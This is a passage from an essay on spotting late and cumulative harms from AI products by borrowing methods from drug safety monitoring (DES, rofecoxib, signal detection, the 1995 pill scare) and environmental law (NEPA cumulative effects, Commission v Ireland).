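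Wanting something more while enjoying it less is a typical early pattern in dependence, so this finding is worrying, though it does not establish dependence. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm models, not the warmest, so a regulator that looked only at the most extreme products could miss the ones to which people become most attached.

A month is short for a habit that may last for years. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start generally still did. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

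With a year between surveys, this is the longest of the three studies, but it has no comparison group of non-users and lost 63% of its participants. The researchers also measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same second survey, so they can't tell which came first. Someone who lost touch with friends after moving might turn to a chatbot as a result. The effects are also small. Intensive early use that continued through the year was associated with a fall in well-being of about 0.03 standard deviations, far too little for a friend or doctor to notice.

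Of the 439 people who responded to the follow-up, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. They chose to stop, so their later well-being is a poor guide to the effect of stopping. Companion apps are normally classed as minimal-risk, so no provider has to run a study that would measure that effect.

### Sameness in writing

Text is unusual because researchers can still get a baseline after the fact, from the large amount that people archived before chatbots existed. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used more than 15 million abstracts of medical papers from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if earlier trends had continued. Some words were far more common than estimated, and from this excess the researchers concluded that scientists had used a language model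 on at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

The baseline is excellent, but the outcome is weak evidence of harm. Many scientists now favour the same few words, which doesn't show that their ideas have become more alike. Journals also have little reason to object when a clumsy abstract becomes a smooth one.

Experiments can test more directly whether AI makes people's writing more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), 118 people in India and the United States wrote about their own culture, with and without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved towards Western styles.

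Contractor and Reyes found no such effect among their undergraduates. A detector flagged 22 percentage points more of the text as AI-generated in the group that could use AI, yet that group's essays were no more alike than the other group's. The students all answered one of a few narrow questions from the same introductory reading, so their essays may have had little room to become more similar. Personal essays about a festival or a favourite food leave more room for individual differences that AI use could reduce.

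None of these studies followed the same writers for years, so they don't show whether people keep the borrowed style when they write alone. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, traces of AI text were gone from essays that participants wrote without AI a week later, which suggests that one afternoon of AI use doesn't change how someone writes. Under the Act, writing tools are minimal-risk, and the duty to mark synthetic text doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing.

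### Young people's jobs

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

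The French and American results are compatible. A firm that stops replacing its juniors keeps nearly the same headcount for several years while the number of young people in those jobs falls. The Canadian result is harder to reconcile, because youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That points to another cause, such as a weaker economy, at least in Canada. Economists can only separate the effect of AI from other causes by comparing exposed and unexposed jobs, and the answer depends on how they measure exposure.

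Losing a job, or never getting one, is a harm in itself. Fewer junior posts would also be a sign of a slower harm, because senior lawyers and engineers learn their trade as juniors. A shortage of experienced people might appear only ten or fifteen years after firms cut back on training. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a chatbot that leads a firm not to advertise the job is normally minimal-risk.

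### A trial that could settle the colonoscopy dispute

Whether AI erodes doctors' skill at colonoscopy would be among the easiest of these questions to settle, because clinics record every examination and researchers already agree on a good measure. A trial would need experienced doctors who had never used the software, and it should start soon because their number is shrinking. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, would get the software at once, and the other half would wait three years. The wait is defensible because Pedersen and colleagues found no benefit from the software for experienced doctors.

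Every doctor would perform 100 unaided colonoscopies before the study starts and another 100 in each of its three years, on days a computer picks at random. At the Polish clinics' pace, 100 colonoscopies a year is about a third of a doctor's yearly work.

Suppose that the waiting group finds adenomas in 28% of examinations and the trial has to detect a fall to 25% in the other group. With the usual settings, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, each group needs

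7.84 × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.03² ≈ 3,400 colonoscopies,

where 7.84 comes from those settings. The formula treats every examination as independent, but a careful doctor is careful every time. If 2% of the variation still lies between doctors after allowing for their baselines, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about three. Each group would then need about 100 doctors, and 120 would allow for some to drop out.

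That makes 240 doctors, compared with 19 in Poland and 13 in Norway. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each experience group to detect a change from 30% to 35%. The same formula gives about 1,370 examinations for that change, so the uncertainty in their results isn't surprising.

At the end of the third year, a random half of the doctors with the software would stop using it for six months. If their unaided detection rate recovered within weeks, they had only become less attentive, and clinics could correct this by scheduling regular days without the software. If it stayed low, they had lost a skill and would need retraining. A difference between the groups clearly smaller than three points would be good evidence that experienced doctors can use the software for years without much damage.

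Even this trial would measure only a sign of harm. Researchers would need about 225,000 patients in each group to detect a rise in later bowel cancers from 21 to 25 per 10,000 patients, and the 240 doctors would examine only about 210,000 people in total in three years. To find out whether lost skill leads to more cancers, researchers would have to search medical records on a national scale after the software is in wide use.

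## Finding a late harm after release: methods from drug safety

Drug regulators already search medical records on that scale. They require far more testing before release than the AI Act requires of a chatbot, but they still assume the tests missed something, because trials are too small to find rare harms and too short to find late ones.

### What a clean trial leaves open

Suppose that 3,000 patients take a new drug in a trial and none of them develops liver failure. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the probability that all 3,000 would escape is

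(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

A trial with no cases is therefore just about compatible with a risk of 1 in 1,000. Under the statisticians' rule of three, the highest risk consistent with a trial that had no cases, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. The cautious analyst in the second section applied it to 100,000 harmless conversations.

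If a drug causes liver failure in 1 in 1,000 patients and a million people take it after release, 1,000 of them will develop liver failure. To rule out a risk above 1 in 100,000, the company would need a trial with 300,000 patients, far more than companies normally recruit before release.

A trial's length also limits which harms it can detect. If the 3,000 patients took the drug for one year, the trial could not reveal a harm that begins in the second. Researchers often add up the time that patients spend in a trial as "patient-years", which can hide this problem. Following 3,000 people for one year and following 300 people for ten years both give 3,000 patient-years, but only the longer trial could reveal a harm that starts in the eighth year. With only 300 people, that trial might still miss a harm that affected fewer than 1 person in 100.

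### Diethylstilbestrol

No trial of normal length could have caught the worst harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors gave to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, studies in the 1950s found that it didn't work, and doctors prescribed it less but did not stop. The institute estimates that 5 to 10 million Americans were exposed, either while pregnant or in the womb.

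Between 1966 and 1969, the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston saw seven young women with clear cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a rare cancer. The hospital had never before recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. The patients' mothers told Herbst that they had taken DES during pregnancy.

Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, tested the suspicion with a case-control study, which works backwards from the disease. They added an eighth patient from elsewhere and matched each patient with four girls born at the same hospital within five days of her. They asked all 40 mothers about the medicines they had taken, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 had.

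The numbers are tiny, but chance is a poor explanation for them. In seven of the eight groups of five mothers, exactly one had taken DES, and each time she was the patient's mother. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, that would happen in one group out of five, so the probability of seeing it in all seven is

(1/5)^7 = 1/78,125.

A better objection was that doctors gave DES to women with difficult pregnancies, and those difficulties might have caused the cancer. Herbst and colleagues did find that the cancer was linked to bleeding and earlier miscarriages, but less strongly than to DES. Sestili points out in *Genital Tract Anomalies and Cancer in Females Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* that some mothers in the comparison group had also had bleeding or miscarriages.

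Starting with women who had taken DES and checking their daughters would have been much less likely to reveal the harm. Herbst and colleagues traced 675 women who had taken DES at another Boston hospital and found one case among their daughters. The National Cancer Institute now puts the risk at about 1 in 1,000 daughters, roughly 40 times the normal risk. The 675 women would have had around 340 daughters, so even with twenty years of follow-up there was about a 70% chance of finding no case.

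The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told doctors in 1971 to stop prescribing DES to pregnant women, but doctors in Europe kept prescribing it until 1978.

Like mesothelioma among shipyard workers, the cancer stood out because it was otherwise rare. DES also caused harms that were far more common. By the age of 45, 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15% of other women, and 53% had delivered a baby prematurely, compared with 18%. Among 1,000 exposed daughters, there would be about one case of the cancer and 180 extra cases of infertility. But a doctor treating one of these women for infertility had no particular reason to ask what her mother had taken thirty years before.

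### Rofecoxib and the disputed 18 months

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, harmed the stomach less than older drugs did. In 2000, the VIGOR trial found more heart attacks among patients taking it than among patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The prevailing explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. In 2002, the FDA initiated a label change to highlight the possible risk, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*.

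The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck ran to test whether rofecoxib could prevent adenomas, the bowel growths that the Polish doctors in the previous section were looking for. In the trial, 1,287 people took the drug and 1,299 took a placebo, with three years of treatment planned. An external safety board recommended stopping the trial on 30 September 2004, about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide.

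Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported these numbers of heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots:

| Period | Rofecoxib | Per 100 patient-years | Placebo | Per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 | 1.33 | 20 | 1.13 |
| Months 19–36 | 24 | 1.71 | 6 | 0.38 |
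| Whole trial | 46 | 1.50 | 26 | 0.78 |

The drug roughly doubled the risk (ratio 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the increase became apparent after 18 months, which suggested that shorter courses were safe.

The table gives only weak support for a delay. In the second half, the rate among rofecoxib patients rose a little, while the rate among placebo patients fell by two-thirds, to a rate based on just six events. The two groups looked alike in the first half, but the confidence interval for those months runs from 0.64 to 2.15, so the drug could already have been doubling the risk.

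The trial also stopped counting a patient's events two weeks after the patient stopped taking the tablets. In the rofecoxib group, 32% of patients stopped early, compared with 25% in the placebo group, and high blood pressure was a common reason. If a patient quit because of high blood pressure and had a stroke a month later, the stroke didn't count. The patients who stayed on rofecoxib may have been those the drug harmed least. HealthDay reported that the statistician Stephen Lagakos made this point about drop-outs in a commentary for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial.

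The journal corrected the article in June 2006, acknowledging a misstatement about the statistical test behind the 18-month claim. Its consultant said nobody could conclude from the data that a shorter course was safe, according to Physician's First Watch (2006). Newer data that included later events suggested the two groups began to diverge after four to six months. Merck stood by the 18-month claim. The cardiologist Steven Nissen told HealthDay (2006) that this cut-off had been the company's main legal defence, and thousands of patients were suing.

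The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed most participants for at least a year after treatment ended. Counting events slightly differently, it found 59 in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, and the drug's effect did not change much over time. The data were consistent with a risk that rose early and stayed raised for a year after people stopped taking the drug. Rofecoxib is therefore a better example of how a small trial can make a harm look late than of a truly late harm. Bresalier and colleagues had reported a pattern they observed, but a doctor could easily have read it as permission to prescribe the drug for a year.

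Regulators and Merck could also have known about the heart risk sooner. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) combined the results of randomised trials in the order they finished. By the end of 2000, the trials included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk with rofecoxib was 2.3 times that of the comparison groups. The length of the trials made little difference. The paper concluded that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier, and called for an explanation of why neither the company nor the regulators had kept a running total. Another team later published a similar analysis of 30 trials. Merck called its methods flawed, and MDedge noted that all of its authors had worked as consultants for people suing the company, but the 2004 paper doesn't depend on that team's work.

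### From a report to a decision

An alert doctor noticed the harm from DES, and a trial designed for another purpose confirmed the harm from rofecoxib. Regulators can't count on either, so they have set up a routine process that starts with voluntary reports.

A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine caused a problem can report it to the national regulator. Britain has the Yellow Card scheme, and the European Union has a database called EudraVigilance. Manufacturers must report too. In the United States, they send expedited reports when a reaction is serious and the drug's label doesn't mention it, as Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* explains. Collecting reports is cheap. The software vendor IntuitionLabs writes that the seven American databases the FDA began merging in 2026, which cover vaccines, devices, food and animal medicines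 as well as drugs, handled about 6 million reports a year for $37 million, or roughly $6 a report.

The next stage is signal detection. A signal is information suggesting that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to justify investigation but not yet proof. The regulator doesn't know how many people took each drug or how many reactions went unreported, so it can't calculate a risk from the reports. It can still check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed this method with the Yellow Card data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*.

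Suppose the database contains these reports:

| | Reports of liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| All other drugs | 400 | 100,000 | 0.4% |

The proportional reporting ratio is

(20 / 1,000) / (400 / 100,000) = 0.02 / 0.004 = 5.

If the new drug were like the others, there would be about 4 reports of liver failure, not 20. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 3.2 to 7.8. Two cases among 100 reports would also give a ratio of 5, but the interval would run from 1.3 to 20, so regulators usually want at least three cases before they take a ratio seriously. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) regularly screens reports from health professionals this way.

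A ratio of 5 doesn't mean that the drug multiplies the risk by five. A newspaper story about liver failure can prompt doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. The other drugs in the database can also distort the ratio. If one of them accounted for 3,000 of the 100,000 other reports and 300 of the 400 cases, excluding it would raise the ratio from 5 to about 19. If every drug caused the reaction equally often, each would have a ratio of 1 and the screening would flag none of them.

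Assessors then have to judge whether the drug is the cause. With a rash, they can ask whether it began soon after the first tablet, faded when the patient stopped and came back when the patient started again. With DES, none of this was possible, because the exposure had ended before the patient was born. In such cases, assessors mainly test rival explanations. For rofecoxib, the 2004 analysis also estimated that naproxen lowers heart risk by about 14%, far too little to explain the VIGOR result. Bresalier and colleagues tested whether rofecoxib did its damage by raising blood pressure. Allowing for blood pressure reduced the risk ratio only from 1.92 to 1.87, so most of the effect probably arose in some other way.

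If the suspicion remains, researchers try to confirm it with separate data. A second case-control study confirmed the DES finding within months. A randomised trial would be more convincing, but doctors can't ethically give people a drug just to see whether it harms them, so it mattered a great deal that APPROVe was already running.

The regulator can then change the leaflet, write to doctors, restrict the drug to certain patients or take it off the market. The FDA had to negotiate with companies over the wording of labels until 2007, when Congress gave it the power to order safety changes to labels and to require new studies of drugs already on sale.

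### When the harm is already common

Someone has to suspect a drug before anyone sends a report, and with common illnesses that seldom happens.

At the rates found in APPROVe, a doctor with fifty such patients on rofecoxib would see about four heart attacks, strokes and similar events in five years, compared with two if none of them took it. No doctor would draw conclusions from that difference. Among a million such patients over one year, there would be about 15,000 events with the drug and 7,800 without it. Suppose that doctors report one in 500 of the events among the drug's users, which gives 30 reports, and that the drug has 3,000 reports of all kinds, so these events make up 1% of the total. If they also make up 1% of the reports for other drugs, the proportional reporting ratio is exactly 1, and it gives no sign that the drug injures 7,200 extra people a year.

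Investigators therefore need to count everyone, including the people whose illness nobody blamed on a drug. There are several ways to do this.

In a cohort study, researchers identify people who took a drug and similar people who did not, then record what happens to both groups. Since 1992, the National Cancer Institute and its partners have followed more than 21,000 mothers, daughters and sons in this way to learn about DES. The study accepts only people from groups that researchers had already identified, because a woman who has just fallen ill is more likely to volunteer than a healthy one, and enough such volunteers would make the drug look worse than it is.

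A **registry** collects every known case of a disease, or every patient who receives a particular treatment. Cases of clear cell cancer now go into a worldwide registry, so researchers can study a disease that most hospitals will never see.

**Linked health records.** Doctors and insurers already record prescriptions and diagnoses, so researchers can compare users of different drugs without contacting anyone. A study of the contraceptive pill used Britain's General Practice Research Database to cover nearly 400,000 years of use by women aged 15 to 39, according to the Guttmacher Institute. About half of that use was of newer pills and half of an older type. Comparing two drugs taken for the same purpose avoids some of the difficulty with studying DES, which was taken by women whose pregnancies differed from those of women who didn't take it.

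The FDA's Sentinel system works with linked records on a much larger scale. The 2007 law required the agency to set up a system covering at least 100 million patients by 2012. Insurers and hospital groups keep their own records. When the FDA has a question, it sends them all the same program, which they run on their own data, and they return only summary results. The FDA used the system early on to check a large number of reports of bleeding among patients taking dabigatran, a new blood thinner. In the records, patients taking dabigatran had no more bleeding than those taking warfarin, the older drug, which suggested that doctors had been more inclined to report bleeding with a new product.

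Even very large databases have limits. The first section's example was a condition that 100 in every 1,000 people develop anyway and a product that adds one more case. By the formula from the colonoscopy trial, detecting that difference would take

7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.101 × 0.899) / 0.001² ≈ 1,420,000 people

in each group. Sentinel has enough people for that. But the product raises the risk by only 1%, and if its users were also slightly older or poorer than the comparison group, that alone could create or hide the whole effect. More data wouldn't help, because the same difference between the groups would remain. For an effect this small, only a randomised comparison is really convincing.

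### Monitoring every medicine

In the European Union, safety monitoring applies to every authorised medicine, including paracetamol tablets and nasal sprays sold without a prescription. The company must have a system for collecting suspected reactions, and must report serious ones to EudraVigilance within 15 days and others within 90. By contrast, the AI Act's monitoring duties begin at the high-risk tier.

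Drug companies look for harms from even very mild products. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022), written by employees of a Mexican manufacturer of eye medicines, covers a glaucoma drug and artificial tears. It compares the voluntary reports of adverse reactions to each product with the reactions researchers found by actively looking for them. Few people would expect artificial tears to do much harm, but nobody could check that without records.

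On top of this common minimum, EU regulators add duties in proportion to what they don't yet know.

- A **risk management plan** accompanies every application for a new medicine. The company lists the known risks, the suspected ones and the missing information, such as the effects of use for many years or in pregnancy, and says how it will find out more.
- In **periodic safety reports**, the company weighs the drug's benefits against its risks again, using all the evidence so far. The standard timetable is every six months for the first two years on the market, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that. Makers of generic copies usually don't have to send these reports, but they must still pass on suspected reactions.
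- The regulator can require a **post-authorisation safety study**, either as a condition of approval or later, if a concern comes up. It can withdraw the authorisation of a company that refuses.
- An upside-down **black triangle** in the leaflet marks medicines under additional monitoring, including those with a new active substance. A sentence beside it asks patients and doctors to report any suspected side effect. The triangle normally stays for five years.

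The risk management plan is the most useful of these for late harm, because the company has to list what it does not know about the drug. If the trials lasted one year, "long-term use" goes on the list, and the regulator can ask at each review what the company has done about it. The periodic reports would also have addressed the complaint about rofecoxib, since the company has to add each new trial to the earlier ones. The black triangle is less useful. It lasts five years, which is enough for many harms, but it would have expired long before the first DES daughter fell ill.

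Safety reports can't replace active suspicion of harm. Unless the regulator insists on a study, a company can describe long-term use as missing information in every report for a decade without starting one.

### Reports that nobody sends

Most suspected adverse drug reactions never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many were in the reporting system. In the median study, 94% were missing. Among serious reactions, 80% were missing in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

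Later reviews find that reporting rates vary widely, and they give no firm overall figure. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national monitoring programme, even though the condition is dramatic and doctors know that drugs cause it. At one Australian hospital, 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report. American estimates of the reporting rate for statins, the common cholesterol drugs, range from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the reaction. Reports have increased since the EU changed its rules in 2012. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes much of the increase in EudraVigilance, the EU's database, to non-serious reactions reported by people who are not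 health professionals, and still calls the extent of under-reporting unknown.

Signal detection would still work if doctors under-reported everything equally. With half the reports missing, the example above would become 10 of 500 against 200 of 50,000, and the ratio would still be 5. Uneven reporting, however, can hide a signal. Suppose that the new drug takes four years to injure the liver, so only a fifth as many doctors make the connection. The drug then has 4 reports of liver failure out of 984, and the ratio drops to about 1, even though the drug has harmed just as many people.

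Reporting also varies by place. The FDA found that the US counties where consumers sent the most reports had higher incomes, more family doctors and fewer rural, Hispanic and American Indian residents. A harm that mainly affected poorer areas could take longer to detect.

Training may improve the reporting of adverse drug reactions. An earlier review found that under-reporting was closely related to what health professionals know and think about reporting. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) set out to update that review in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*. *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, a summary for family doctors of the review by Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, supports training. Training can persuade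 a doctor to report a suspicion, but it does much less to uncover a harm that no doctor suspects.

### The 1995 pill scare

A regulator that finds a real signal can still do harm by announcing it badly. On 19 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain the hormones gestodene or desogestrel, carried about twice the risk of blood clots in the veins as older pills. The committee issued the warning before the studies behind it were published. *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'* (Mansour and Szarewski, 1999) reports that many doctors heard about the warning from the news before their official letter arrived, so they had little to tell the patients who rang that morning.

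The danger to any one woman was small. The Independent's *The risks of telling all* gave a rate of 1.5 cases per 10,000 women, so even a doubling would mean only about one extra clot per 10,000 users. The Independent's *Health* put the risk of a clot during pregnancy at twice the risk with a third-generation pill. A woman who stopped taking a third-generation pill and became pregnant therefore doubled her risk, whereas switching to an older pill would have halved it.

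Many women stopped taking the pill, and in a Bristol survey 12% said they had done so immediately. The Independent reported from official figures that the national abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women in October 1995 to 16 in June 1996.

Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, estimated the effect by comparing conceptions shortly before and shortly after the announcement, allowing for the season and the mother's age. Conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by 9% and births by 6% to 7%. Most of the increase was among women under 25 and women of lower social class. The comparison is fairly convincing because hardly anything else that affects pregnancy would have changed nationwide in those few weeks.

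Regulators had reason to expect this. After a similar pill scare in the Netherlands in 1977, abortions rose by 22% and births by 6%, and pill use and the abortion rate took five years to return to their earlier levels.

The committee seems to have been right about the drug, though it misjudged how people would react to the news. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, a French study, reports that research since 1995 has shown a higher risk of clots with these pills than with the older ones. This casts doubt on Del Bono and colleagues' claim that later evidence disproved the extra risk, and it weakens the case that the committee should have kept quiet.

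France had its own scare in the winter of 2012 to 2013, with a very different outcome. It began after a young woman who had had a stroke while taking a third-generation pill sued the manufacturer and the regulator. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, reports that use of third- and fourth-generation pills fell by 45% within a year, as women moved to older pills, implants and intrauterine devices. Hospital admissions for clots in the lung fell by 341, or 11%, among women of child-bearing age, with no such fall among older women or among men of the same age. The French regulator thought that the change of contraceptives might explain the drop. One year's figures can't prove it, but the comparison groups make it plausible. Prescrire complained that women had needed a media scare to get this benefit, when regulators could have acted years earlier.

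## Limiting the total from many small sources: methods from environmental law

Drug regulators find a harmful product by looking for one that stands out from the rest. That method doesn't work when two hundred farms pollute a river about equally, so environmental lawmakers and regulators have spent about fifty years trying to find ways to limit the total pollution.

### Decisions that nobody made

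In the 1950s, a slow, uncomfortable passenger train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weather. When conditions allowed, many people went by car, bus or plane. The railway didn't earn enough to continue the service and ended it in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers.

The economist Alfred Kahn (1966) called this "the tyranny of small decisions". He argued that if a hundred consumers each choose option x, and the market responds with one large decision, X, "it is not necessarily true that those same consumers would have voted" for X (quoted in Futility Closet, *A Closed Road*, 2016). Each traveller had compared one trip by car with one trip by train, but nobody had asked them whether Ithaca should have a railway.

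Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the idea to nature. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared as people converted hundreds of small plots without an overall plan. The Florida Everglades dried out in the same way, as people kept adding canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami.

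Odum wanted stronger national agencies and scientists trained to study whole systems, but didn't expect much. Politicians find it easier to decide about a single plot of land than to plan for a region.

People may want the combined result of many small decisions even if they never chose it. Odum's claim that the public would "probably" have voted to keep the marshes was a guess, and the people of Ithaca could regret losing a train they seldom took without having to pay for it. A better test would have been to ask how many of them would have paid a yearly fee to keep it. Similarly, chatbot users never voted for a world in which most people consult a chatbot every day, but many of them might if asked.

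### Assessing a project together with its neighbours

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued binding rules that extended this duty to cumulative effects. The council defined these as the combined impact of a project and all other past, present and expected human actions on the same environment, "regardless of what agency (Federal or non-Federal) or person" is responsible.

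Suppose that a river can absorb 100 tonnes of nitrogen a year. Farms and sewage works already release 98 tonnes into it. A housing estate that has its permit but no residents yet will add 3 tonnes, and a proposed farm would add 1. On its own, the farm would use 1% of what the river can absorb. Under the 1978 definition, the agency has to consider the farm's nitrogen as part of a total of 102 tonnes, which is more than the river can absorb.

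The handbook by the Council on Environmental Quality, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), breaks the work into eleven steps, most of which belong to four tasks:

1. Set the boundary. It should follow the river and everything that drains into it, whatever county lines it crosses, and the period studied should run past the end of the project, because the damage may.
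2. Establish the baseline: the river's condition, how it has changed, and how much more stress it can bear.
3. List the other actions that affect the river, including private ones and those still being planned.
4. Judge whether the total is significant by comparing it with the level at which the river deteriorates or, if nobody knows that level, with regional or community goals.

The agency should then change the project if necessary and monitor what happens. Adding up tonnes may not be enough, because effects can interact. In the handbook's example, nutrients and heated water together remove more oxygen than the two would separately.

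According to the handbook, this went badly. Agencies wrote about 45,000 short assessments in a typical year and only 450 full ones. They used the short assessment to decide whether a project needed a full one, but short assessments tend to underestimate cumulative effects. In a sample of 89 from the first half of 1992, only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Responsibility was also scattered, and one mile of the San Francisco Bay delta could depend on decisions by more than 400 agencies.

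### How the American duty weakened

American agencies now have much more freedom to leave cumulative effects out of their environmental reviews. The Council on Environmental Quality dropped its definition of the term in 2020 and restored it in 2022, as Paterson (2026) recounts in *After Cumulative Effects*. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had directed the council to issue rules. The council then concluded that without the order it might have no authority to bind other agencies, and it withdrew all its rules effective 11 April 2025. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2026) confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. The term "cumulative effects" came from those rules and does not appear in the relevant section of the National Environmental Policy Act.

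A lower court had faulted the federal rail board for not studying the extra drilling and refining that would come from a railway linking oil fields in Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records that the Supreme Court reversed this ruling 8 to 0 on 29 May 2025, holding that the board need not consider projects separate in time or place from the railway. The majority reasoned that the board can't be held responsible for the effects of oil wells because it has no power over them.

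Scarlett's (2025) memo to federal agencies, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, applied the ruling broadly. Under the memo, agencies need not analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, that fall outside their authority or that a third party would have to start. They may still do so if they think it would help them decide.

Paterson argues that the ruling itself curtails cumulative analysis, because the test is now whether an agency regulates the source of an effect rather than whether the effect is foreseeable. The first year of cases suggests a narrower effect. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of dozens of decisions, notes that the Court did not specifically address cumulative effects. Agencies won more than 80% of the cases, but they could still lose if they ignored obviously adjacent projects or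 skipped the cumulative analysis. Those cases mostly arose under the old rules, and many agencies' new procedures no longer require a separate cumulative analysis, so the withdrawal of the rules may matter more than the judgment. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, also found that courts repeatedly declined to require analysis of projects beyond an agency's jurisdiction.

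Congress may make the change more permanent. In December 2025, the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, which would write the Court's deference to agencies into law. The bill had not advanced in the Senate by spring 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*.

An AI company could use the Court's reasoning to challenge any law that required it to assess the combined effect of every company's chatbots, by arguing that it has no power over its competitors. Three justices, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, wrote that an agency must study an effect only if it could act on the information. Only a body with authority over all the chatbots, rather than an individual provider, could act on information about their combined effect.

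### Commission v Ireland

The closest legal precedent for a challenge to risk tiers is *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), a European Court of Justice case about Irish bogs.

A 1985 EU directive required member states to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment because of their "nature, size or location". For some kinds of project, including peat extraction, states could set thresholds to decide which ones needed an assessment. Ireland set its thresholds by area. A developer needed no assessment to cut peat on up to 50 hectares, plant up to 70 hectares of new forest, or reclaim up to 100 hectares of land for another use.

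The European Commission objected that a project below the threshold escaped assessment even if it lay in an especially sensitive place or was one of many. On Clonfinane Bog, which the authorities had marked out for conservation, a company began cutting peat in 1994 on an area below 50 hectares. By the time anyone asked about an assessment, in 1996, the works covered more than 50. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a survey found 59 new reclamation sites where bulldozers had levelled the limestone, and holy wells and ancient field systems had disappeared. The sites covered 256 hectares in total, an average of about 4 hectares each, far below the threshold of 100.

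Ireland argued that the directive allowed countries to set thresholds and that the Commission had not shown that anyone had abused them. It also argued that the duty to consider projects in combination dated only from a 1997 amendment, that other laws protected valuable bogs, and that the Burren sites covered less than 1% of the area. It said the cost of assessing every small plot would end farmers' traditional right to cut turf for their own fires.

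The Court sided with the Commission on peat, forestry and land reclamation. A country may use thresholds to help decide which projects need an assessment, but it may not exempt a whole class of projects in advance unless all of them, "when viewed as a whole", are unlikely to have significant effects. Ireland admitted that no peat project had ever undergone an assessment, even though small producers had mechanised and bogs were disappearing. A size threshold was therefore unlawful if developers could get round it by splitting projects.

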